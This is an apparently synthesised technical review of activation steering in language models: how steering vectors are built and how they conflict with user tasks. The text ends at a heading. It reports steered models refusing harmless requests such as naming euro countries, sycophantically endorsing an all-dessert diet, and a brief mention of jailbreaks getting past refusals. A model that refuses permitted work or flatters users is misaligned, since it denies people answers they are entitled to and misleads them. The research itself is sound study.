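# Conflicts Between Activation Steering and the User's Task in Language Models

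## What activation steering does and how it can conflict with a task

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word, without changing its weights, the parameters set in training. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests more often, flatter users less or hold a persona. Basic steering applies the same change to every request, so it can ruin answers on unrelated subjects. In *Don't Lose Focus*, which mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered a model toward power-seeking and then gave it school arithmetic problems. One problem said that Ashley's pizza delivery costs 15 dollars and asked how much she should pay in total if she tips a fifth of that. The model correctly answered 18 dollars without steering, but when steered it replied that the problem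 had no solution because the cost of the pizza was missing.

The researchers picked this example from replies that an automatic screen had flagged, so it is not typical, but 11% of the steered replies across 100 problems wrongly claimed that information was missing. The steering objective, meaning the behaviour that the developer wants to produce or suppress, is power-seeking in this example. The required answer, meaning the one that the user's prompt calls for, is 18 dollars. Seeking power does not require overlooking a price. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to attention shifting away from the numbers in the prompt. Understanding how that could happen requires a rough picture of the inside of a language model.

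### From prompt to next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, selects one as the next token, appends it and repeats the process. Language models are usually transformers, which consist of a stack of layers where each layer processes the output of the one before it.

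First the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the model that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied, the list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each token's vector then travels up the stack, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at each layer as a plain sum:

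h after the layer = h before the layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward network's contribution

The feed-forward network works on one token's vector at a time, while attention carries information between tokens. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. Each token also has a value, the information it can pass on, and the head adds a weighted mixture of these values to the stream. The weights sum to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. When the model works out Ashley's bill, the figure 15 is several tokens back and can reach the current position only through attention.

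After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel between the model's components. This makes it a convenient place to intervene. A vector added at layer 13 enters the input of layer 14 and, unless a later layer cancels it, carries through every later layer to the final probabilities.

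### Building a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. For short-sightedness, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researchers run the model on two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the short-sighted answer and one in the letter of the patient answer, and record the residual stream at that letter in a chosen layer. Averaging over many pairs, often hundreds, gives the steering vector v:

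v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without the behaviour)

Everything else in the two copies is the same, so the hope is that the subtraction leaves only the behaviour. While the model writes its reply, the researchers add the vector to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it.

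Suppose a toy model represents each token with two numbers. The first tracks refusal, the second tracks progress on a sum, and the model refuses whenever the first is larger. Directions in real models don't have such neat labels. Two examples of refusal have activations (3, 2) and (5, 0), with mean (4, 1). Two examples without refusal have activations (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1).

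Now the user asks for a harmless sum, which gives h = (0, 4). Without steering, the model answers. At α = 1 the activation becomes (3, 3), a tie. At α = 2 it becomes (6, 2), and the model refuses. The vector harms the task both by raising refusal and by lowering the arithmetic component, which it does because the contrast examples happened to differ there too. Removing the arithmetic component from the vector would fix only the second problem. With v = (3, 0) and α = 2, the activation is (6, 4), so the arithmetic component stays at 4 but the model still refuses.

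Braun calls directions that overlap in this way "entangled" and cites an example from earlier research, in which steering toward positive sentiment also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The value of α means little without the lengths of v and h. In the toy case, v is about 3.2 units long and h is 4, so even α = 1 adds a vector about four-fifths as long as the activation it changes. Residual stream activations differ in length between models and usually grow from layer to layer, so the same α can make a small change in one model or layer and a large change in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength, the length of αv divided by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Many other papers give only α, which makes their results hard to compare.

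Steering vectors also come from elsewhere:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once, and a feature that goes with the wanted behaviour can serve as the vector.
- Learned vectors come from optimisation: Braun describes early work that started from random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model produced a target sentence.
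- Attention-query vectors, which *DISCO* (2025) introduced alongside vectors for attention values, go into a head's queries and so change which tokens it attends to.

The pizza failure came from an attention-query vector, so it is not direct evidence about CAA. Sparse autoencoder features gained a poor reputation as steering tools after they performed worse than simple alternatives on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, where selecting and labelling the features better brought them close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

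### Why steer at all

A developer who wants a politer or more cautious model could ask for one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, or fine-tune the weights. Steering lets the developer adjust the strength of a trait without rewording a prompt. Another reason to steer, according to *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), is that a persona set by prompt can shift with phrasing and order. Steering also takes less compute than fine-tuning, though the difference can be modest. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector for Llama 2 7B Chat, and ten minutes on two to fine-tune the model on 1,000 examples.

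A steering vector can also add to the effect of a system prompt. On questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes from its developers, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible option an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt raised that to 0.79, and the prompt and the vector together raised it to 0.93. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector to a prompt that asked for sycophancy instead lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.63.

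Safety researchers also turn to steering because fine-tuning and filters keep failing against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) hoped that acting on refusal directly would work against any attack. They found a feature that was active while Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and held it at a high value in every conversation. At their stronger setting, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 56% to 33%. A system prompt advising the model to consider safety lowered it to 29%, which is why any claim for steering needs to be compared with a prompting baseline.

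### Agreement, interference and direct conflict

How much steering interferes with a task depends on how its objective relates to what the prompt asks for. Sometimes the two agree. Phi-3 Mini refused 58% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuard, a collection that includes disguised requests, and 91% with its refusal feature held at 10. Refusal was the required answer to those prompts, so steering improved performance on the task. Persona steering can also support the task. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026; hereafter *Persona Collapse*), a study of models as advisers, reports that a vector for constructive pushback raised the rate at which an instruction-tuned model challenged users who needed challenging from 16% to 39%.

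In a direct conflict, the steering objective favours a different answer from the one the task requires. The setting that made Phi-3 Mini safer also raised its refusals of WildGuard's safe prompts from 6% to 41%. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, and the model refused when asked to name two countries that use the euro.

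Among persona steers, sycophancy shows the conflict most plainly. Panickssery and colleagues presented Llama 2 7B with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, the model replied that this was a great idea. At α = −2, it politely declined to recommend the diet, so reversing the vector's sign served the task. The pushback vector caused a milder form of the same problem, raising unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

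Grading also creates a conflict, because a persona can favour a different score from the one the rubric requires. Wu and Henriksson steered models that were marking short school answers. Steering toward "evil" or "impolite" made the marks harsher, and steering toward "good" or "optimistic" made them more lenient. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from "evil" raised the average mark by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

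In the pizza problem, the objective and the task are unrelated, yet performance on the task still drops, so neither description fits. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same with refusal. Phi-3 Mini lost accuracy on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests, falling from 82.5% to 70% on arithmetic at the milder setting. It didn't refuse any test questions, so over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) cannot explain the loss.

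The persona evidence comes from the other half of Wu and Henriksson's study, in which steered models wrote the school answers and GPT-5.2 marked them. Steering Qwen3-4B toward humor lowered its average mark by 0.42 on the same scale. Steering it toward seriousness or factual precision also lowered its marks, though neither seems likely to conflict with a marking rubric. Such a conflict may still explain part of the effect of humor, since the drops were far larger on open-ended English questions than on science. The failures included invented evidence, internal contradictions and planning notes left in the answer.

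Qwen3-32B showed no significant effect, but the steering may have been weaker relative to its activations, because the study used the same raw multiplier of 2 in every model. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger models resist this kind of damage.

Plain steering adds the same term αv whether the prompt is a request for bomb instructions or a question about the euro, and whatever the model was already going to do. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this second problem as a major limitation of CAA, which cannot adjust for how much of the behaviour a context already shows. In the toy model, a harmful request at (5, 1) that the model would refuse anyway gets the same push as the harmless sum at (0, 4). A developer who wants to treat the two differently has to add a gate, a rule for when to steer, as Lee and colleagues did.

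Inspecting the vector beforehand doesn't help much either. Earlier work cited in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the similarity between two steering vectors is by itself a poor predictor of what steering will do. Researchers have mostly measured side effects after steering.

### The benchmarks

Those measurements rely on a handful of standard tests:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.
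- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, chosen to exclude those that a simple text search could answer.
- HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a described event.
- GSM8K, the source of the pizza problem, contains arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a required format.
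- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people would give a false but popular answer.
- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups, some of which the accompanying text leaves open, so that the right answer is "unknown".

TruthfulQA scores mean different things in these two studies. Luo and colleagues used the benchmark to measure how well they had steered toward truthfulness. O'Brien and colleagues steered toward refusal, and used TruthfulQA to check whether steering had harmed the model's performance.

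## What decides whether the steer or the prompt determines the answer

A programmer who asks for a chart in Seaborn, a Python plotting library, might get one in the more common Matplotlib if the developer has steered the model toward it. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tested such conflicts with five pairs of programming languages or libraries. They added a steering vector for one member of a pair while the prompt explicitly requested the other. Steering often overrode the request in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeGemma-7B, and had a more moderate effect in Llama-3.1-8B. It worked best toward common choices such as Python and NumPy, and less consistently toward rarer ones such as Boost, a collection of C++ libraries.

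The models already preferred the common options and rarely produced C++ or Boost when a prompt named neither option. Raising the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 in CodeGemma-7B gave the Matplotlib and Seaborn vectors more control over the choice of library, but beyond a moderate strength the code became repetitive or incomplete. The outcome therefore depends on the model's default preference, the prompt and the steer. The simplest theory is that their effects add in log-odds.

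### Why steering might add to the log-odds

Suppose the model has to choose between A, the required answer, and B, the answer that the steering objective favours. The final matrix gives them the scores z_A and z_B, and softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The ratio of the two probabilities then depends only on the difference between the scores:

log(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B

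This is the log-odds of A, or L for short. It is positive when A is ahead, negative when B is ahead and zero at a tie. If A and B are the only possible answers, the probability of A follows from L:

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The graph of this function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep around 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

Steering affects the answer through the model's output scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the readout, the step from activations to scores, as approximately linear. The scores for h + αv are then roughly the scores for h plus α times the scores that v would produce alone. The second part doesn't depend on h, so each unit of steering strength lowers the log-odds of A by the same amount for every prompt. This also explains why steering has no effect when a concept is present in the activations but doesn't line up with the output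 scores, and why the result is unpredictable when the vector's own scores fall on unrelated tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of steering subtracts 1 from the log-odds of the required answer. If the answer has a 95% probability before steering, its log-odds start at ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Two units of steering reduce them to 0.94, a probability of 72%, and three units reduce them to −0.06, or 49%. If the answer starts at 60%, its log-odds are only 0.41, so its probability falls below 50% within half a unit.

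| Units of steering | Required answer held at 99% | Held at 95% | Held at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 60% |
| 1 | 97% | 87% | 36% |
| 2 | 93% | 72% | 17% |
| 3 | 83% | 49% | 7% |

The same push thus has little effect on an answer the model strongly favors but overturns one it favors only weakly. How visible the damage is depends on how the model picks its output. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, errors on the 95% question increase gradually as the push gets stronger. If it always gives the most likely answer, its output is unchanged at two units but has switched by three. A benchmark that scores only the top answer can therefore miss most of the decline in the correct answer's probability.

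### The belief-dynamics model

This account still lacks a term for the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) supplied one by treating the model as if it were updating a probability by Bayes' rule. The model's "belief" in a concept, such as a persona, is the probability it assigns to that concept. In Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds beforehand (the prior) plus a term for how much better the evidence fits the concept than its opposite.

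The evidence in their experiments consists of in-context examples: questions with answers, placed in the prompt before the real question. If every example matches the persona, an ideal Bayesian would add the same amount for each. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less and less from additional examples, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as a power of their number, N, with an exponent below one. Steering contributes a constant for each unit of strength, whatever the context contains, which is why they describe it as a change to the prior. In this report's notation, their model is:

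log-odds of the persona = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the starting preference, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence and δ sets how quickly further examples lose value. The persona becomes the likelier answer when the sum passes zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which that happens:

N* = [−(b + aα) / γ]^(1/(1−δ))

In another invented case, suppose b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of N. Without steering, the persona takes over at 36 examples, where the square root reaches 6. Two units of steering toward the persona lower the threshold by 20 examples, to 16, and two units against it raise the threshold by 28, to 64. The shifts differ because each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

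The sigmoid explains the sudden switch. When the probability is around 50%, a change of 0.1 in the log-odds moves it by about 2.5 percentage points, but around 99% the same change moves it by about 0.1 points. As a prompt grows or the steering gets stronger, behaviour can therefore stay almost constant and then change quickly over a short range, even though the sum inside the sigmoid changes smoothly. The code results are loosely consistent with the equation, since a common library starts with a higher b than a rare one. However, Rahman and colleagues counted which library each program used and did not measure log-odds, so their study cannot test the equation.

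### How well the model predicts personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not raise the average score.

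The researchers made the steering vectors with CAA, added them at layer 12, and placed between 0 and 128 examples in the prompt. For each combination of strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the persona-matching answer over 100 randomly drawn sequences. They then fitted the equation's four parameters, a, b, γ and δ, to the resulting 725 averages per dataset. To test the equation, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing values. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. The predicted crossover points, N*, correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

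This experiment comes closest to a direct conflict when the examples call for the persona and the vector pushes against it. Negative steering moved the learning curve to the right, so the model needed more examples before it took on the persona. With many examples, however, the prompt overcame the steering, and the model matched the persona almost every time at all strengths within the range that the equation covers.

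The correlation was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, although this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples. For traits that the model was more likely to endorse from the start, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. The researchers also tried a task without personas, in which the examples swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news. The correlation on this task was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples to learn the new labels.

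These are strong results for an equation with four fitted numbers, but the experiments tested only personas and relabelled sentiment, not factual answers in general. They also measured the probability of a single short answer, so they provide little evidence about long replies, in which a model can drift toward the steering objective and later return to the task. The prompts used examples that all supported the same behavior. Users more often state a request once or supply a document, and nobody has shown that the same curve describes the effect of such prompts.

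The equation also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, that range was −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond it, the probability of the persona-matching answer drifted toward 50%, even with very long contexts, whereas additivity predicts near-certainty in one direction or the other. At such strengths, neither the steer nor the prompt determines the answer. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect, which may reflect either the model or the way the researchers made the vectors.

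### Averages and individual prompts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 contexts because they wanted to describe the model's typical behaviour, and they note that the equation fits averages better than raw data. An average can change smoothly while individual prompts behave quite differently. If the log-odds fell by 2 for half the prompts and stayed the same for the rest, the average would fall by 1, even though no single prompt's log-odds fell by that amount.

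Braun measured the steering effect on each input by taking the difference between the two answers' scores with steering and subtracting the same difference without it. An input is "anti-steerable" if the result is negative, meaning that the vector shifted the scores in the wrong direction. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for prompts whose scores show no meaningful shift, and reports that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 shifted the scores for almost all of them, but it made many replies incoherent or off-topic.

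A constant shift therefore describes a population of similar prompts reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably predict how steering will affect any one of them. A developer who knows that the model gives an answer 95% probability still can't tell from that number how strong the steering must be to change the answer.

### When the model already favours the wrong answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge the constant shift more sharply in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. A model can express one answer in many ways, such as "18", "$18" and "the total is eighteen dollars" in the pizza problem. Yu and colleagues group all the continuations that lead to an answer into its "answer basin", and the answer mass is their total probability. For a multiple-choice question, they let the model choose an option letter, average its scores over different orderings of the options, and convert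 the averages into masses.

They hypothesize that directions researchers label "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" largely track answer mass. Such a direction would separate high-probability answers from low-probability ones, and would look like a direction for correctness because models usually assign higher probability to correct answers.

They first tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that assign a score to an activation. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to give the answer with more mass the higher score. On the 1,165 four-option test questions of ARC-Challenge, these probes still scored the correct answer highest 69.7% of the time in Gemma-3-4B-PT and 78.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ranking the options by their average log-probability as text put the correct answer first 55.6% and 50.0% of the time, respectively.

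The steering experiment added a CAA-style vector, made from correct and wrong answers, to Gemma-3-4B-PT. It used two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench (a set of multiple-choice questions about safety). On each, it compared questions where the correct answer started with more probability mass than the wrong one and questions where it started with less. The BBQ test had 100 questions of each kind and the SafetyBench test had 300. Both tests used the same vector, at multipliers from 0 to 0.10.

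On both benchmarks, whichever answer started ahead, correct or wrong, gained log-probability relative to the other. Yu and colleagues present the size of the effect as curves with 95% intervals, without printed values. They measured changes in log-probability, not how often the model's top answer changed, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect in one 4-billion-parameter model but not how many extra mistakes it would cause in use.

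An identity helps to compare this with the belief-dynamics model. Let the gain of an answer be the logarithm of its mass after steering divided by its mass before. Then:

log-odds after = log-odds before + (gain of the correct answer − gain of the wrong answer)

This is true by definition, so the two theories differ only about the bracketed term. In the belief-dynamics model, it has the same value for every question. In Yu and colleagues' account, its sign depends on which answer was already ahead. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, which correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and −0.41. A constant shift of 0.5 toward the correct answer raises these rates to 71% and 52%. Doubling the log-odds instead, which is one simple way to favour whichever answer leads, gives 69% and 31%. The second kind of steering makes the model more confident without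 changing its accuracy.

Neither pattern can hold for all vectors, and the way Yu and colleagues made their vector probably explains much of the difference. They used only questions on which the model already preferred the correct answer, so averaging over the pairs could not separate correctness from the model's preference. When they used questions on which the model gave the wrong answer more probability, still subtracting wrong from correct, the new vectors pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection.

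The same explanation doesn't seem to fit the persona results. Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the persona answer rose with steering strength at different context lengths, until it reached its ceiling. Llama-3.1-8B initially rejected the personas, so if the vectors had only pointed toward unlikely answers, their effect should have reversed once enough examples made the persona answer the more likely one. Persona vectors therefore seem to carry some information about the persona itself, which supports the constant shift in the setting where Bigelow and colleagues tested it.

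The practical risk for developers is that a truthfulness or safety vector works on questions the model would have answered correctly anyway but strengthens its mistakes on others. Average accuracy on an ordinary benchmark could hide this, since the unsteered model may already answer most of the questions correctly. Testing the vector separately on questions the unsteered model gets wrong would reveal the problem.

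### When the prompt changes what the labels mean

If steering changes which task or answer a model believes is right, the steered output should still adapt when the prompt changes how to express that answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* A function vector is the average output of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the demonstrations in the prompt are scrambled.

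In the remapping experiment, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. A second version swapped the labels but kept the task the same. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B followed the assigned mapping on 93.3% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 70.3%. A vector that represented "the correct answer" should have pushed toward the first label in one version and the second label in the other.

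Shih and colleagues split the steering effect into a part that follows the correct answer when the labels are swapped and a part that stays with the same label. The first part was slightly negative in both models, at −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so on average it pointed away from the correct answer. The second was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. On average, then, the vector in Qwen pushed toward the same label in both versions, by about 1.4 when that label was wrong and 0.8 when it was right. Llama's weaker performance on the label mapping doesn't explain its result, because the first part became more negative when the researchers kept only the pairs that the model had solved in both versions.

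A user could easily create this kind of conflict by accident, for instance by asking for "0" to mean yes. The unsteered models adapted to the instruction, but the effect of steering did not change with it. This fits the constant-shift account, in which the push ignores the prompt, but here the push favored a word rather than a concept. The persona experiments suggest the opposite, because "Yes" and "No" matched the persona equally often there and steering still had a consistent effect. Some vectors therefore seem to act on a meaning and others on a token.

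Other results from the same study make it hard to take the word "belief" literally for function vectors. For one task in each model, Shih and colleagues compared the vector with the change in activation that working demonstrations produce at the same layer. The vector was 77 times as long as that change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they scaled it down to the same length as the change, it had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task, scaled to the original vector's length, raised the target answer about as much as the correct task's vector did, though in Llama only the correct task's vector worked.

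Another experiment added vectors at an early layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. If the model had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, subtracting the original vector should have mattered much less.

In a contrasting experiment, the researchers changed the information a model works from. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the activation at one written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the puzzle and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% for equally complex random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly,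 which a simple push toward one answer could not have achieved.

### Stored knowledge against the context

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers factual answers, which the persona experiments left out. A model may have stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while a passage in its prompt gives the capital as Lyon. Lou and colleagues looked for a direction that determines which answer the model gives. They averaged the activations for questions asked alone, subtracted the average for the same questions with a misleading passage, and added the difference, scaled by α, at the last token of the prompt. A positive α pushes the model toward its stored knowledge, and a negative α pushes it toward the context.

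On NQ-Swap, a set of real questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the stored answer alone 33.7% of the time. Steering toward the stored answer raised that share to 56.8%. The share rose from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B, from 42.2% to 59.0% for Mistral-7B and from 46.5% to 54.6% for Qwen3-8B. Steering toward the passage raised the share of answers taken from it by between 6 and 19 percentage points. Part of the steering effect may come from the mere presence of a passage, because vectors made with agreeing or irrelevant passages pointed in similar directions, though their effects were weaker. Their cosine similarities were about 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

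Lou and colleagues also strengthened the contextual evidence in steps and steered Llama toward stored knowledge at each one, which allows a rough check on additivity. The last column of the table below converts their percentages into log-odds.

| Strength of the context | Stored answer, unsteered | Stored answer, steered | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 56.8% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 1.03 |
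| 4 | 25.4% | 53.6% | 1.22 |
| 8 | 17.1% | 47.9% | 1.49 |

Stronger context lowered the share of stored answers both with and without steering, as the belief-dynamics model predicts. But as the context got stronger, the effect of steering toward stored answers grew by more than half, while the effect of steering toward the context shrank. Steering toward the context raised the share of contextual answers from 49.4% to 55.5% at the weakest level and only from 73.5% to 74.8% at the strongest, a smaller rise in log-odds as well as in percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because a share of questions is not the model's probability for a single answer. Still, it suggests that the effects of steering and context are only approximately additive when the evidence is a passage rather than a list of examples.

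Whether it helps to steer toward the supplied information or toward stored knowledge depends on the task. The RGB benchmark supplies deliberately false passages and counts the passage's answer as correct. Steering toward the supplied information raised Llama's score there from 62% to 82%, but the same steering would have hurt a user who wanted the true answer. Steering toward stored knowledge also lowered accuracy on questions without a misleading passage. Llama answered all of these correctly when unsteered, but its accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0% on four datasets when steered. The steering objective agreed with the required answer on these questions, so the loss did not come from a direct conflict.

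Steering hardly changed some answers. One prompt contained the claim that George V Coast is part of Africa and asked for its continent. The model answered "Africa" without steering and still did at +3.0, although it gave the right answer, Antarctica, when asked without the passage. Stored answers could be just as resistant to steering. Another prompt asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania and included a passage naming Kentucky. The model kept answering "Ukraine" under negative steering down to −1.0.

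Additivity allows for such cases, because an answer's initial log-odds may be so high that even strong steering doesn't overturn it. Alternatively, the vector may have had no effect on that prompt, as with the anti-steerable inputs. The replies alone don't show which explanation is right, so one would have to check whether the answer's log-odds fall as steering strength increases.

In other failures, the model combined the two answers or gave a third. When steered toward the passage, it once said the Titanic sank in "Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean", combining the false answer with the true one. When asked when the military last drafted people, it replied that it was during the Vietnam War, with or without steering. The stored answer was 1973 and the passage's answer was the 7th century, so an equation for the odds between those two does not cover this reply.

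## How a model returns to the task while still being steered

In a long reply, the steer and the prompt compete at every token. As the reply grows, the model also reads its own earlier words, including any nonsense that steering has produced. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that this sometimes brings the model back to the question. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it toward human body positions.

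The model replied that the method depends on body position. It told the user to stand with both feet together, lean forward with closed eyes and count each "zap" felt in the body. After similar instructions for sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the new explanation still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics. The researchers call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance, or ESR.

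### How often models recover

The experiment used 38 "explain how" questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve quadratic equations. For each trial, McKenzie and colleagues picked a random sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, for every generated token. They left out the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to that question. They also left out features with abstract labels, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as a departure from the topic.

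Without steering, the five models the researchers tested averaged between 88 and 92 points out of 100. The researchers then set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30. Most first attempts either stayed largely on topic or went completely off it, so this average does not represent a typical attempt.

A judge model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started over. The judge then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. A reply counted as ESR only if the steered model started over and improved on its first attempt.

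Of 4,877 steered replies from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% restarted and improved. The share that restarted and improved was below 1% for each of the four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2). No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so these models don't normally restart. Llama-3.3-70B also ranked first with each of four other judge models. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. When the steering vectors were made from activations for random Wikipedia article titles instead, 3.6% of 278 replies restarted and improved.

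### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

Weak steering leaves little to correct, and strong steering disrupts the correction as well as the first attempt, so the output breaks down into repetition. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B and found that recoveries were most common just below the strength at which first attempts averaged a score of 30. Restarts were most likely to improve the answer at a somewhat weaker setting, where 83% of them did.

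The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 replies. At the peak, 2.7% of replies (about six) restarted, and 1.0% (about two) restarted and improved. These rates are lower than in the main experiment because the sweep did not adjust the strength to each feature, so the steering was too strong for some features and too weak for others.

### How much of the recovery comes from the text

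A model may restart its answer because it monitors its own activations and detects the interference. It may also restart because the text so far is off topic, such as a paragraph about zaps in answer to a question about probability, and returning to the question is a sensible way to continue. To separate these explanations, the researchers placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies at the start of new replies, which Llama-3.3-70B then continued without steering.

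With off-topic text inserted, the unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without a monitor of internal states.

It is less clear whether steering also makes restarts rarer. To get long enough stretches of off-topic text, the researchers had to exclude questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early, which lowered the steered rate. The 7.4% rate from the main experiment is about the same as the unsteered rate with the shortest inserted text. The difference in success is harder to dismiss, and it would make sense if steering continues to affect the second attempt.

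Staying on topic after the restart could also be an effect of the text, since each sensible sentence makes another one more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 ESR episodes, scoring only the continuation, on a separate relevance scale:

| What came before the steered continuation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered model, matched in length | 30.4 |
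| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The matched text raised the score by about 22 points and the natural recovery raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the model's own correction, which may be a stronger context than the matched text because it explicitly rejects the unrelated topic. Restarting may also activate internal mechanisms that counteract the steering, or the model may use the disturbance to identify what to suppress.

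Selection probably also accounts for some of the remaining half. An episode counts as ESR only if the second attempt was better than the first, so the natural recoveries were successes by definition, while the other continuations were not filtered for success.

### Features that contribute to restarts

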